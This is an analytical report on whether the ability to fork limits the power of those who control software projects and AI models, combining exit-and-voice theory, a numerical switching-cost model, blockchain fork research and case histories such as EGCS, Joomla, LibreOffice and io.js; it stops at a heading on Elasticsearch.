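# Does the ability to fork limit concentrated control over software and AI models?

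## What is a fork, and why might it limit a controller's power?

In software, a fork is a copy of a shared project that continues as a separate project, with its own people and decisions. Open-source licences allow anyone to make one. Many programmers regard that permission as the main check on a project's controller, meaning the person, company or group that decides what happens in it. If a controller behaves badly, users may leave and continue the project from a copy of the code.

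OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, announced on 19 March that it would buy Astral, a company whose free tools many Python programmers use every day. The most important of them, uv, installs the packages that a Python program needs and keeps them from clashing. *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty* (Willison, 2026) put its downloads at more than 126 million in the previous month. Nobody asked uv's users about the sale, but any of them could have forked uv that same morning, which means copying its source code, changing it and publishing it under a new name, without paying OpenAI or asking its permission. Douglas Creager, who works at Astral, wrote that day that because of the licences, users could "fork and move on" in the worst cases. Willison left open whether enough people would do so. OpenAI promised to keep supporting the tools, and new public versions of uv continued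 to appear, including Astral's *Release 0.12.0* (2026) in July.

### Which copies count

The word "fork" also has a much weaker everyday sense. GitHub, where many projects keep their code, defines a fork in *About forks* as any new repository that shares its code with an original, or "upstream", repository. A programmer typically makes one to prepare a change, then asks the upstream project to accept it. Karl Fogel, in *Forks*, part of a handbook on running open-source projects, traces this sense largely to GitHub's decision to say "fork" instead of "clone". A copy made only to propose a change does not count as a fork here. Peterson (2019), in *Governance without rules*, gives a usable test: a real fork sets up a new centre of development, and nobody expects it to contribute its work back to the old one.

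Fork counts depend on which sense of the word is used. *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017) found that the median failed project it examined on GitHub had 400 forks in the everyday sense, but hardly any of those copies continued the work. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024) cites a count of only 13 forks in the strict sense before 1998 and describes them as still fairly rare, although GitHub has made them easier to start.

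Nobody is willing to maintain those 400 idle copies, but they mean that a controller cannot easily withdraw code that people have already copied. If the owner of a public repository makes it private, the public forks stay public, and if the owner deletes it, GitHub makes an active public fork the new upstream for the rest.

### What the licence lets a leaver take

Copyright normally forbids copying and changing other people's code. An open-source licence gives everyone permission in advance to run the program, study it, change it and pass it on. The owner may later relicense the project, which means releasing future versions on different terms. But people who already have an earlier version can generally keep using it under the original terms.

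Permissive and copyleft licences both allow forking, but they set different conditions on reuse. A permissive licence, such as MIT or BSD, sets few conditions and lets anyone build the code into a closed product. A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. Under a permissive licence, the people running the fork may sell a closed version of it, which can help them raise money, but the old controller may also use their improvements in a closed product without sharing any code in return. Under a copyleft licence, each side can use whatever the other publishes.

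Two gaps weaken that balance, both described by the open-source licensing lawyer Richard Fontana in a talk reported in *The exploitation paradox in open source* (Brockmeier, 2026). First, a company that owns all the copyright in a copyleft program, usually because contributors signed over their rights, can sell proprietary licences to it, while developers of a fork cannot. Second, the GPL's duty to share begins only when somebody distributes the program, so a company that offers a modified copy over the internet from its own servers may keep its changes to itself. The Affero GPL (AGPL) extends the duty to such services, but Fontana doubts that it was well designed for the purpose and notes that companies often use it as part of a scheme for selling proprietary licences.

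### Exit, voice and leaving with a copy

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives the standard account of how people respond when an organisation they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Parents at a failing school, for example, can move their child or press the school to improve. Loyalty leads some people to stay and argue when they could leave. When the organisation is a monopoly, people have no alternative to move to, so they can only use voice or put up with the decline, as many do.

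Nyman and Lindman (2013), in *Code Forking, Governance, and Sustainability in Open Source Software*, argue that the mere possibility of a fork governs a project at three levels: software, community and business ecosystem. At the software level, it makes it harder for a vendor to exploit customers through planned obsolescence, forced upgrades or the end of support, since somebody else can keep the old version going or make it work with rival products. At the community level, it protects developers against a company that buys a project and tries to make it private. Their main example is MySQL, a database program whose original developer forked it to create MariaDB out of concern about how its new owners would govern it. At the ecosystem level, firms can build on one another's code and compete with it. Red Hat, for example, earned more than a billion dollars in revenue from software largely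 based on forks of other people's programs.

Nyman and Lindman claim that forking makes lock-in and planned obsolescence "all but impossible to implement" in open source. But they define a fork broadly, as any reuse of existing code in a separate project, so some of their evidence concerns ordinary reuse and has little to do with restraining anyone. They also say that enough people must care about the project to keep the copy alive, which is hard to achieve when a program has millions of users but only three people who understand it.

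Berg and Berg (2020), in *Exit, voice, and forking*, present forking as a further option beside Hirschman's exit and voice. Someone who exits usually goes to a competitor, if there is one. People who fork leave as a group and take a copy of the institution with them, so the old and new versions share a history and then diverge. Berg and Berg also call this a form of group secession, so it can also be seen as a kind of exit. A fork makes exit possible even where the controller has no competitor, because the leavers create one. But unlike a customer changing shops, people who fork have to agree on a plan and then do the work, which each of them would rather leave to somebody else. Forking resembles voice in needing this kind of organisation.

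Their historical examples apply the idea to whole societies. They treat the British settlement of Australia in 1788 as a successful fork of Britain, and New Australia, a communal settlement that Australians founded in Paraguay in 1893, as a failed fork of Australia. By 1897 the colonists had gone back almost entirely to individual ownership. These cases illustrate well how much a new society inherits and how little its founders can redesign. They are weaker evidence about whether forking restrains power, because the British government set up the Australian colony itself and the convicts did not choose to leave.

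Berg and Berg collect figures on why people fork software. Researchers who studied 566 forked programs on SourceForge, an older code-hosting site, could identify 381 motives, of which only 4 were disagreements within the community or breaches of trust. Most of the people involved wanted different features or a version for other machines. In a study of 26 larger and more mature projects, however, 46 per cent of the forks, or only about a dozen, arose from governance problems or cultural differences. The contrast makes sense, because there is more power to fight over in a large project.

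### Can leaving make things worse for those who stay?

Hirschman argued that easy exit can weaken voice, because people who leave no longer press for change from within. When the parents who care most about a school move their children elsewhere, the school loses its most persistent critics, and its officials may be glad to get fewer complaints.

The same can happen in software, where the people able to start a fork are those who know the code well and care enough to argue about it. Once they leave, the controller hears fewer informed complaints on behalf of the ordinary users who remain. The worst arrangement may be one in which leaving is easy for a few experts and hard for everyone else, because too few people leave to hurt the controller, and those who stay have lost the people who spoke up for them.

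One reply is that actual departures weaken voice, but complaints get a better hearing when the people making them could leave. In *Social and Political Infrastructure*, another part of the handbook, Fogel argues that a split usually harms everyone, so people become more willing to compromise as the threat grows more serious. Leaving is also less final in software than in schooling. According to *Forks*, some developers often keep working openly for both projects and carry improvements between them. Hirschman's worry is therefore strongest when a small, skilled group has already left, and much weaker while a large group is still deciding whether to leave.

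### Network effects and switching costs

Much of what keeps people using a product is unrelated to its licence. A network effect is the rise in a product's value to each user as more people use it. A telephone, for example, is useless to someone who owns the only one. The effect is weaker for a programming tool, but more users still mean more guides, add-ons, bug reports and colleagues who already know how it works. A switching cost is the money, time or functionality a user loses by moving to an alternative.

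These two obstacles affect a fork differently. A fork starts out nearly identical to its upstream, so a user who switches then has no new commands to learn and few files to rewrite. This gives it a large advantage over a rival program written from scratch, but the advantage shrinks as the two versions diverge. Network effects work against the fork from the start because the upstream has all the users. Even if every user would prefer the fork if the others moved too, they might all stay because nobody wants to move first.

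Nyman and Lindman note that a fork also cannot copy trademarks, brand recognition or the existing base of developers and users, and *Forks* adds hardware and money in the bank. If most of the developers work for one company that opposes the fork, they are unlikely to join it, even those who privately want it. In the talk that Brockmeier reported, Fontana said that in most cases people cannot easily fork a project in practice, and that this is increasingly true. Fontana would like a right to exit, backed by a right to compete, to be recognised in open source as a separate freedom.

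### Replacement, concession and prevention

A fork can restrain a controller in three ways. It can replace the controller, when developers and users move to the copy and the old project declines or adopts the copy's code. It can win a concession, when the controller drops a plan or shares authority because others have begun a fork or the controller believes their threat to start one. The possibility of a fork can also prevent abuse, when the controller avoids it because it would lead to a fork.

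Replacement leaves a public record of two projects, their dates and their users. A concession leaves a record of a demand and a change of course, though the controller may have had other reasons to back down, such as bad publicity or lost sales. Prevention leaves very little evidence, yet Fogel gives it the most weight. *Social and Political Infrastructure* compares the head of an open-source project to a ruler whose subjects could copy her whole territory at any time and move to the copy. Fogel writes that revolts are rare "because the dictator compromises first".

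This may well be right, but it is hard to test because the rarity of forks doesn't show why a project is quiet. The possibility of a fork may be holding the controller back, but it may also be that the controller has no wish to abuse anyone, or that the users have given up.

Better evidence could come from mailing lists, board minutes and internal emails released in lawsuits, which sometimes record why a controller abandoned a plan. A mention of the risk of a fork there would be strong evidence that it restrained the controller. Comparisons could also help. Peterson contrasts open-source projects with the bodies that write industry standards, whose members usually cannot take the work elsewhere because adoption depends on the body's reputation. Those bodies have elaborate rules to protect fairness, while many open-source projects have almost none. This fits the theory that the ability to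 fork limits a controller's power, although Peterson notes that standards bodies also need such rules to satisfy antitrust law. The most informative comparison would follow one controller over time. If a company moves an essential part of its program onto its own servers, where nobody can copy it, and then raises prices or restricts what users may do, the possibility of a fork probably contributed to its earlier restraint. Fogel, Peterson, and Nyman and Lindman do not attempt this kind of measurement, and argue instead from experience and cases.

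### The layers of AI infrastructure

uv is code, which is the easiest part of the AI industry to copy. Above the code is distribution: the project's name, the registries where people look for packages, and the update channel, meaning the servers from which installed software fetches new versions and add-ons. A group that forked uv could reproduce all of this, but would have to do so under another name and then persuade people to change their settings.

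The owner of an open-weight model lets others download its trained parameters and run it themselves, usually without the data needed to train it again. A closed model stays on its owner's machines, and outsiders can only send it requests. Anyone who runs a model also needs computing power, meaning chips, data centres and electricity, which they must buy or rent whatever the licence permits. Access means the accounts, prices and terms through which a company decides who may use its service and for what. A programmer who loses access to a closed model may be entitled to complain or switch to a competitor, but can't fork the model without a copy of it.

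## When is a threat to fork believable?

A threat to fork is believable when the controller expects users to fork unless the controller gives way. The controller has little reason to expect this if the people making the threat would be worse off after leaving. The model below illustrates when they would be better off, using numbers invented for this report.

### A model with a thousand users

Suppose N users share a program. Because of the network effect, each user gets a benefit b from every user of the same version. The controller then makes a change that harms each user by d, such as introducing a fee or removing a feature. Anyone who moves to a fork avoids this harm but incurs a switching cost s. All amounts are in the same unit, say hundreds of dollars over the next few years.

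If everybody moves together, nobody loses any network benefit, so leaving pays when d is greater than s. Someone who moves alone loses the benefit of the other N − 1 users, and gains only when d is greater than s + b(N − 1), even if the fork costs nothing to run. A group of k users loses the benefit of the N − k who stay behind. The group must also maintain the fork, which means fixing bugs, closing security holes and publishing new versions. If this upkeep costs F and the members share it equally, each of them gains by leaving when

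d > s + b(N − k) + F/k

The right-hand side is the most harm the controller can impose before that group would gain by leaving. With N = 1,000, b = 0.01 and s = 2, it takes these values:

| Who leaves | Upkeep the leavers share | Limit on the harm |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 together | 0 | 2 |
| 600 together | 0 | 6 |
| 600 together | 120 | 6.2 |
| 600 together | 1,200 | 8 |
| 600 together | 2,400 | 10 |
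| One user alone | 0 | about 12 |

The controller can do six times as much harm to users who decide individually as to users who act together, even with the same code and licence. If coding agents cut upkeep by 90 per cent, from 1,200 to 120, the limit for the group of 600 would fall only from 8 to 6.2, because the switching cost and the lost network benefit would remain. If upkeep doubled, the limit would rise to 10.

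### Who pays for the upkeep?

If 600 users split a fork's upkeep of 1,200, each pays 2, but an open-source licence does not oblige anyone to pay. Each user can download the fork for free, and one missing contribution is unlikely to decide whether it survives. If all 600 reason this way, which economists call free-riding, nobody maintains the fork. A controller who understands this may ignore a petition with 600 signatures if none of the signers has offered money or time.

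One large firm can change this. Suppose 400 of the 600 users work for it. Before upkeep, each of them gains d − 6 by leaving with the group. When d passes 9, their combined gains exceed the upkeep of 1,200, so the firm does better to leave and pay all of it than to stay, even if the other 200 users contribute nothing. The limit of 9 is slightly worse for users than the 8 they would get if all 600 shared the upkeep equally, but it no longer depends on collecting 600 separate payments. A company with another reason to pay, such as a cloud provider that sells the program as a service, might do so at a lower d. If it would cover the upkeep in any case, the limit for the 600 falls to 6.

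### Why staying and leaving can both be stable

Now let d be 7 and let a sponsor cover the upkeep. Each of the 1,000 users would gain 5 if they all moved together. But a user who expects the others to stay would lose about 5 by moving alone, and so stays too. If the others have already moved, the same user gains by following them. Everyone staying and everyone moving can therefore both last, because nobody gains by being the only one to switch.

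A critical mass lies between the two. Once that many users have left, each remaining user gains by following, even without an agreement. The critical mass is about 400 users at a harm of 4 and about 250 at a harm of 7. At a harm of 12, the first user gains by leaving alone. The table's limits for 600 users are therefore cautious, since they assume that the other 400 stay whatever happens, perhaps because their employers chose the program or because they never hear of the fork. A group that can count on being followed can credibly threaten to fork at a lower level of harm.

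Expectations have the same power in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985), which models firms whose products are identical except for their networks of users. Buyers form beliefs about how many customers each firm will have, and the firms take those beliefs as given when they choose how much to sell. An outcome is an equilibrium only if the beliefs turn out to be correct. If all the products work together, the only equilibrium is one in which the firms share the market equally. Otherwise there may be several equilibria, and if network benefits are large compared with what buyers would pay for the product on its own, one firm can hold the whole market simply because everyone expected it to.

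While a fork remains compatible with its upstream, people who leave keep part of the benefit they got from those who stayed, so they lose less than b(N − k). Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to resist compatibility, even when society would gain from it, while firms with small networks tend to favour it. Katz and Shapiro also distinguish a common standard, which all the firms must accept, from an adapter, which one firm can build alone. An open licence makes an adapter easy to build, though the upstream developers may keep changing the program in ways that break the adapter.

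Their model covers a single period and has no existing users to win over. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) starts with an old product that people already use and a new one that arrives later. In the 1986 model, according to the survey *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), identical users arrive over time and choose a product on arrival. The first to pick the new product bear most of the loss from being incompatible with everyone else. Users may therefore stay with the old product even when moving would be better overall, which Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia. In the example with a harm of 7, the first 250 people to leave would each be 2.5 worse off until others joined them.

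Farrell and Saloner also describe the opposite mistake, excess momentum, in which newcomers choose the new product without regard for the users they leave behind on the old one. Katz and Shapiro (1992) likewise give conditions under which a market moves too quickly to new, incompatible technology. In the threshold model, this can happen at a harm of 9 and an upkeep of 1,200. The 600 who leave gain 1 each, but if the other 400 cannot follow, they lose 6 each, so users as a whole are worse off by 1,800. A credible threat to fork may restrain the controller, but carrying it out can still harm users overall.

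Farrell and Saloner also found that a temporary price cut can keep a rival out permanently. A software controller might do something similar by suspending an unpopular change, waiting for the fork's volunteers to leave, and then bringing the change back. Users who have won a concession would therefore benefit from keeping the fork alive for a while, but somebody has to pay for that too.

### How users can coordinate

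In an earlier model by the same two economists, users choose one after another and see every previous choice. The first can safely move to the better product because the second will then prefer to follow, as will each user after that. Farrell and Klemperer find this argument fairly convincing for two groups but much less so for many users, because the first user would have to rely on a long chain of reasoning about what everyone else will do. Moving first is easier for a large user, since its move changes the incentives of all the others at once. For example, if the firm with 400 users trusts the rest to follow, paying for the whole fork becomes worthwhile once the harm passes 5, and at that level 400 users are enough to make following worthwhile for everyone else.

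Talking helps most when people agree on which fork to join. The opponents of a controller may all want to leave but disagree about who should run the fork, and two rival forks are much weaker than one. If each fork has 300 users and an upkeep of 1,200, the limit on the controller rises from 8 to 13. Farrell and Klemperer call this failure splintering. One of their examples is the fax machine, invented in 1843. Incompatible systems held it back until manufacturers agreed on a common standard in the late 1970s.

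Users could also sign pledges that bind them only if enough others sign, so that nobody risks moving alone. Farrell and Klemperer consider such contracts promising in theory, but people seldom use them.

Liebowitz and Margolis are more sceptical about the problem, and argue that ownership and contracts can resolve many network effects. For example, the owner of a new product can charge early users very little and earn the money back from later ones. I expect this to work less well for forks, because under an open licence usually nobody has an exclusive right to charge later users.

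### What formal models of blockchain forks add

A blockchain is a record of transactions copied across many computers. On Bitcoin and similar systems, operators called miners compete to add the next block of transactions, and the winner earns newly created currency. A chain split divides a blockchain into two that have the same history up to the split but follow different rules afterward.

Biais, Bisière and colleagues (2019), in *The Blockchain Folk Theorem*, model how miners choose which branch to extend. They assume that miners rationally maximize their expected reward, and that a branch's currency is worth more when more miners work on that branch. The basic version also assumes that everyone sees each new block immediately. One stable outcome is the single chain that Bitcoin's inventor intended, but there are others. For example, an arbitrary signal may lead miners to expect a move to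 a new branch, and each then follows because rewards on the abandoned branch would be worthless.

A lasting split also needs miners with a vested interest in one branch. Miners cannot spend their rewards at once (on Bitcoin they wait 100 blocks), so those who have earned a lot on one branch lose if that branch is abandoned. Biais and colleagues show that this interest can keep a minority working on a branch that the majority has left. The result requires miners large enough to affect a branch's value, which was realistic in May 2018, when ten mining pools had about 86 per cent of Bitcoin's computing power. *Blockchains, Coordination, and Forks* (2019) identifies both the wish to coordinate and vested interests in actual chain splits. In ordinary software, a company that has built its products around the upstream version has a similar reason to stay with it.

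Abadi and Brunnermeier (2018), in *Blockchain Economics*, focus on users and are more hopeful. They compare a blockchain with a central record-keeper, who can charge high prices because nobody else may write to the record and a rival may be unable to copy it. On an open blockchain, anyone who follows the rules may become a record-keeper, and a fork keeps all the existing information. They argue that this "fork competition" removes the inefficiencies that switching costs create. A fork also gives holders of the old currency an equal amount of the new one, so they have more reason to learn about the fork than about a currency they would have to buy.

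Copying the records would lower s in the threshold model, perhaps to zero. That alone would reduce the limit for a lone user only from about 12 to about 10, because the network effect would remain. Abadi and Brunnermeier model the coordination problem as a global game, in which players have slightly different private information and cannot be sure what the others will do. Because of this uncertainty, their model has one outcome, while Biais and colleagues find several. Abadi and Brunnermeier also assume, for most of their analysis, that each user relies on only one ledger.

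Their hopeful conclusion depends on open entry. If only approved record-keepers may take part, they have future profits to protect and can collude to stop a competing fork from surviving. Open entry removes those profits, but the fear of losing them also encouraged honesty, so the system must instead make cheating expensive by requiring miners to spend computing power. Software may face the same collusion problem where only a few companies can afford to run a fork at scale, since each might prefer a private deal with the controller.

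### Unequal users, trust and deliberate obstacles

Real users differ in how much a change hurts them and in how much others gain from their presence. Berg and Berg therefore treat a new cryptocurrency's success as depending partly on which users switch to it and whether it can attract new ones. A controller can exploit these differences by buying off the one user whose threat protects the rest. If it offers the firm with 400 users a discount and the firm stays, the other 200 must cover the upkeep of 1,200 themselves, and the limit for them rises to 16.

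The model also leaves out the risk that the fork will fail or that its leaders will behave badly. Suppose the 600 users think there is an even chance that the fork will collapse at once, and that they would then incur the switching cost again to return. Even with free upkeep, the limit rises from 6 to 10. Well-known maintainers, or a funder who commits money for several years, can therefore make a threat more credible before anyone writes code.

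Finally, the controller can partly choose the switching cost. Farrell and Klemperer describe firms that raise it through contracts or needless technical incompatibility. Gillette and its rivals, for example, tried to make razors that accepted only their own blades, while making blades that fitted one another's razors. In the threshold model, raising the switching cost s from 2 to 6 raises every limit by 4. A controller who plans to impose more harm later would raise the switching cost first, while users still have little to complain about.

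A controller has a reason to allow forking, because customers who fear exploitation may refuse to adopt a product at all. Farrell and Klemperer note that a company may license a second supplier to reassure them. An open-source licence can serve the same purpose by letting anyone become that supplier. This reassurance helps a controller most while it still needs to attract new users, and less once it has nearly all of them.

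## Which early forks replaced or changed the people in charge?

### How often do forks last?

Most forks that programmers still talk about succeeded, which makes forking look more effective than it is. Robles and González-Barahona (2012), in *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, tried to get beyond the famous examples. In August 2011 they searched the English Wikipedia for "software fork", went through about 1,500 pages and kept 220 cases. To count, a fork needed a new name, a copy of the code, its own infrastructure (such as a website and mailing lists) and a separate community of developers. They then looked up why each fork began and whether each side was still active, and reported outcomes for 218 of them:

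| Outcome | Forks |
|---|---|
| Both projects continued | 95 |
| Only the fork continued, after the original stopped or seemed likely to | 44 |
| Only the fork continued, for other reasons | 21 |
| Only the original continued | 30 |
| Neither continued | 19 |
| The two merged again | 7 |
| Other | 2 |

The fork outlived the original project in 65 cases, about twice as many as the 30 in which the original outlived the fork. But in 44 of those 65 cases, the developers forked because the original had stopped or might stop, so there was often no active controller to replace. The other 21 forks and the 7 mergers, about 13 per cent of the total, may have displaced the people in charge. That figure may be too high, since some of the originals could have ended for unrelated reasons and some mergers simply meant dropping the fork. It may also miss concessions made in some of the 95 pairs that continued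 side by side, which Robles and González-Barahona did not record.

Only 45 of the 220 forks arose mainly from a wish for more community control or from disagreements among the developers. These motives can be hard to separate from technical ones. For example, some people forked Pidgin, a chat program, after its developers refused to let users resize the box they typed in. Robles and González-Barahona classified this fork as technical but thought the dispute was about more than the box.

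Their sample still favours successful forks, because encyclopedias seldom mention a fork that collapses within a month. Many of the forks were also young. LibreOffice, for example, was less than a year old when they compiled the list. Zimmermann (2020), in *A first look at an emerging model of community organizations*, notes that forking was much more common, and much less final, than programmers and researchers seemed to believe. The six cases below are all famous, so they can show how a fork changes who is in charge but not how often this happens.

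### EGCS and GCC, 1997 to 1999

GCC is a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. In the 1990s it belonged to the Free Software Foundation (FSF), which Richard Stallman had founded to promote software that anyone may copy and change. Several groups had tried for years to get their improvements into GCC. Joe Buck, one of the developers who left, described the problem in a reply to a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN (rsidd, 2022, *Two visions for the future of sourceware.org*). Buck recalled that the FSF had gone about two years without a release, and that one overworked person entered every change. Buck and others also feared that marketing staff at Cygnus, a company that sold support for GCC, would reserve the only usable C++ compiler for its customers.

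*A new project to merge the existing GCC forks* (Henkel-Wallace, 1997) announced EGCS in August 1997 with a list of 25 names. Many of the groups involved already had their own versions of GCC, which EGCS brought together. The developers started from a recent development copy, so they kept the previous 18 months of work. They had to use a new name, but they kept assigning the copyright in their code to the FSF, so the FSF could later adopt that code without legal difficulty.

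They also avoided an open break. Buck told the crossgcc mailing list (2000) that they had presented EGCS to Stallman as an experiment and that Stallman had given "sometimes grudging approval" to the major decisions. Buck (2003) later said that repairing the rift took about a year of delicate discussion. In April 1999, Stallman announced in *New maintenance team for GCC* (1999) that the EGCS steering committee would become GCC's official maintainer, responsible for changes and releases. The EGCS code became the official GCC code.

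The fork therefore replaced the people who ran GCC, then rejoined the project, while the FSF kept the copyright. The evidence that the fork caused the change is strong here, because years of argument had failed, yet the FSF adopted the developers' code, procedures and committee within two years of their leaving. According to a reader's comment under LWN's *A new GCC runtime library license snag?* (2009), most serious users had already switched by then. Buck wrote that Stallman was also partly persuaded by the prospect of making the better compiler available to everyone, including people who were not Cygnus customers.

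### Mambo and Joomla, 2005

Mambo was a program for building and managing websites. Miro International, the Australian company that first released it, owned the trademarks and at least some of the copyright. In August 2005 Miro set up a foundation to govern the project. In *Mambo Open Source Development Team Letter to the Community*, Eddie, Sakic and colleagues (2005) objected that Miro's chief executive, Peter Lamont, had appointed the board without consulting the developers' two representatives. They also accused Miro of breaking a promise to give the foundation the copyright. All 19 core developers signed the letter and left the project.

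The foundation's board gave Miro's side in *The Mambo Open Source Controversy* (Shreves, 2005). It said that Miro employees held only two of the five board seats, and that the developers had published their letter without warning anyone or seeking a compromise. But the board also said that Miro had taken control quickly after learning that the developers' plans differed from what they had told the company. If those plans included leaving, the prospect of a fork led Miro to tighten its control.

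The developers could take the code, which was under the GPL, but not the name. Their first release, Joomla 1.0, was the last stable version of Mambo with fixes and a few new features. Its release notes explained how to move an existing site and stated that only a few add-ons might need changes. *Mambo Executives, Developers Fight for Project Control* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2005) quotes Andrew Eddie, who had led the Mambo project, as saying that this was hardly a fork because it was the "same project, same team". Joomla counts as a fork here because Miro found new developers and Mambo continued separately.

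Miro then made a concession. According to the Mambo Foundation's *Newsroom* (2006), Lamont signed a deed in December 2005 that transferred the copyright and trademarks to the foundation. In a press release reposted in *The end of Mambo?* (Artemis, 2006), Martin Brampton, Mambo's new lead developer, described the copyright transfer as an answer to the former developers' complaint. But the people who had demanded this concession had already left, and in April 2006 the foundation admitted that it did not yet own the trademarks. Brampton left the project soon afterwards.

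Mambo's last release came in 2008, while Joomla's developers still publish new versions in 2026. Joomla replaced Mambo, and the most obvious cause is that the whole team left. Miro also made this more likely by losing the second team's trust.

### OpenOffice and LibreOffice, 2010

OpenOffice.org was a free office suite sponsored mainly by Sun Microsystems. Its original charter promised an independent foundation, but after ten years nobody had created one. Oracle bought Sun in 2010, and many volunteers distrusted its plans. According to *A brief history of LibreOffice*, by one of the volunteers, the French and German language communities had begun preparing a fork early that year. In September, The Document Foundation (2010) announced LibreOffice and invited Oracle to join and donate the OpenOffice.org name.

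Those who left included several project leads and five of the eleven members of OpenOffice.org's Community Council, but most of the programmers still worked for Oracle, according to Datamation's *OpenOffice.org and the Unnecessary Ultimatum*. Google, Novell, Red Hat and Canonical supported the fork. Those who left took the code, and people could keep their existing files because both suites used the OpenDocument format, an international standard. eWeek's *OpenOffice.org Launches LibreOffice Suite to Break Free of Oracle* reported that Canonical and Red Hat also promised to include LibreOffice in Ubuntu and Fedora, their versions of Linux. Many users would therefore get the fork without having to choose it.

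Oracle declined the invitation, and the chair of the Community Council told members who supported the new foundation to leave the foundation or resign from the council. In 2011 Oracle gave OpenOffice to a different body, the Apache Software Foundation. In research summarised in LWN's *Paper*, Jonas Gamalielsson and Björn Lundell found that LibreOffice had so far been better at attracting contributors than Apache's version.

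LibreOffice replaced OpenOffice as the main centre of development, but its developers never got the two things they had asked Oracle for, its participation and the OpenOffice name. It is unclear whether the fork drove Oracle out, because Oracle had acquired the suite along with the rest of Sun and might have stopped paying for it anyway. In that case, the fork mainly ensured that a working alternative was ready when Oracle lost interest.

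### io.js and Node.js, 2014 to 2015

Node.js lets programmers run JavaScript, the main language of web pages, on servers. Joyent, a cloud company, controlled the project, and by 2014 many contributors were unhappy with its slow releases and Joyent's final say over decisions. Most of the leading contributors started a fork called io.js. *What can an open source fork keep, and what stays behind?* (Robertson, 2026) quotes the fork's promise of "faster and predictable release cycles" under open governance. The contributors took the code and could still use nearly all the add-on packages written for Node.js, but Joyent kept the name.

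Joyent agreed to hand Node.js to a neutral foundation, and in 2015 its chief executive, Scott Hammond, publicly endorsed governance by a "neutral, community-driven forum". The io.js developers voted to join the foundation, and that September the two projects released a combined version, Node.js 4.0. The contributors could again use the name that most users knew, and Joyent no longer controlled the project.

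The fork probably hastened this concession, but Joyent was also under other pressure. It had set up an advisory board in October 2014, before io.js appeared, so complaints were already having some effect. Large companies that relied on Node.js also wanted a neutral owner. Through the fork, the contributors proved that they could publish regular releases without Joyent. The merged project then adopted much of their way of working.

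### Spanish Wikipedia, 2002

Wikipedia's early editors could fork too, because its licence let anyone copy the articles. The project still depended on Bomis, an advertising-funded web company, when Larry Sanger, who helped run Wikipedia, mentioned in February 2002 that the site might soon carry advertisements. Many of the most active Spanish editors objected to a company earning money from volunteers' work. They copied the Spanish articles to a new site, Enciclopedia Libre, on a server at the University of Seville.

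Wikipedia did not introduce advertising. It moved from a .com to a .org address later in 2002, and in 2003 its co-founder Jimmy Wales created the non-profit Wikimedia Foundation to run it. The Spanish Wikipedia grew slowly at first but eventually overtook Enciclopedia Libre. The fork never replaced the original or merged with it, but the editors who left got most of what they wanted.

The fork may well have helped keep Wikipedia free of advertisements, because it made the danger of alienating volunteers vivid when Wikipedia had few of them. But Bomis had only raised the possibility of advertising and had no firm plan for it. Editors in other languages also disliked the idea, and online advertising paid poorly after the dot-com crash.

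### Why XEmacs never took over

Stallman wrote GNU Emacs, a text editor for programmers. In 1992 Lucid, a software company, grew tired of waiting for the next version and released its own, which later became XEmacs. *Forks and Spoons* (danny, 2026) reports that the two competed for about two decades and borrowed each other's best ideas, until XEmacs faded and its users returned to GNU Emacs. The competition may have improved both editors, but Stallman's project remained under the FSF throughout.

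The FSF controlled the original project here, as it had with EGCS. It required contributors to GNU Emacs to sign over their copyright. In another LWN reader comment, *I am afraid emacs is becoming irrelevant*, skissane (2008) recalls that several XEmacs developers could not or would not do so. Even if the two sides had settled their technical disputes, the FSF could not simply have adopted the XEmacs code as it had the EGCS code. Robles and González-Barahona describe a similar problem with the Linux developers' fork of the GNU C library, a set of basic functions that other programs use. Nobody could establish who had written some of the changes, so the GNU project would not accept them. Linux eventually went back to the GNU version.

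### What the successful forks had in common

In most of the successful forks, the active developers left together and joined the same project. Coordination mattered as well as numbers, as the threshold model would suggest. Before EGCS, GCC's critics had split their effort among several forks and changed little. Arriving late can also hurt a fork. MiaCMS, a later fork of Mambo, entered what CMS Report's *Rest in Peace MiaCMS* called a crowded field, and its developers soon moved on to another program. LibreOffice is the main exception among the successful forks, because most of OpenOffice's programmers stayed with Oracle. Other companies supplied LibreOffice with developers and brought the software to users.

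Users could also switch to the forks with little disruption. OpenOffice.org documents still opened in LibreOffice, most Mambo add-ons worked with Joomla, and programs written for Node.js generally ran on io.js.

The successful software forks were also run by bodies that the old controller did not dominate. GCC's steering committee was formed in 1998 to stop any person or company from taking control. Such a body gives rival companies a place to work together, and it lets the old controller give up control without handing the project to a competitor, which probably made Joyent's decision easier. But a neutral body does not necessarily attract developers. *The Schisms of Open/Libre/Only Office*, on Heather Meeker's blog, describes Apache as ending up with an OpenOffice brand that nobody wanted to develop, and reports that LibreOffice's own community has since split. The people who run a foundation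 can also become controllers whom others want to leave.

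## Did forks restrain companies that changed their licences?

Since 2018, many disputes over forks have begun with a change of licence. A company builds a popular open-source program, sees larger companies make money from it, and puts future versions under terms that stop them. *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, a 2024 study by Dawn Foster, counts about 18 projects whose owners had done this. Only five of those projects had forks that lasted, and those five belonged to Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis.

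### What a company needs in order to relicense

Whoever owns the copyright in a program can offer the next version on any terms. In a project with many contributors, each normally owns the copyright in their own code, so the company needs their permission to change the licence. Many companies get it through a contributor licence agreement (CLA), which people sign before the project accepts their work. A CLA may transfer the copyright to the company, or let contributors keep it while allowing the company to license their code however it likes. Without a CLA, a permissive licence may be enough, because it already allows reuse in closed software. Linux is much harder to relicense, because it has a copyleft licence and thousands of copyright holders.

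Contributors may not notice that an agreement they have signed lets a company release their code on closed terms. According to LWN's *HashiCorp's license change* (2023), HashiCorp once stated in its contributor agreement that the purpose was to keep its projects under free and open-source licences. It removed that statement from a later version, but both versions let it release outsiders' code on closed terms.

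A fork can start from the last open version, which keeps its old licence, but it cannot use code the company later releases under the new terms. That includes security fixes, so the fork's developers must write their own. Waiting to fork makes forking harder. Dirk Riehle, who studies commercial open source, warns about companies that first adopt a restrictive but free licence and later start charging. Users who won't pay would then have an ageing version whose licence makes it hard to build a community around a fork.

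### Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, 2021

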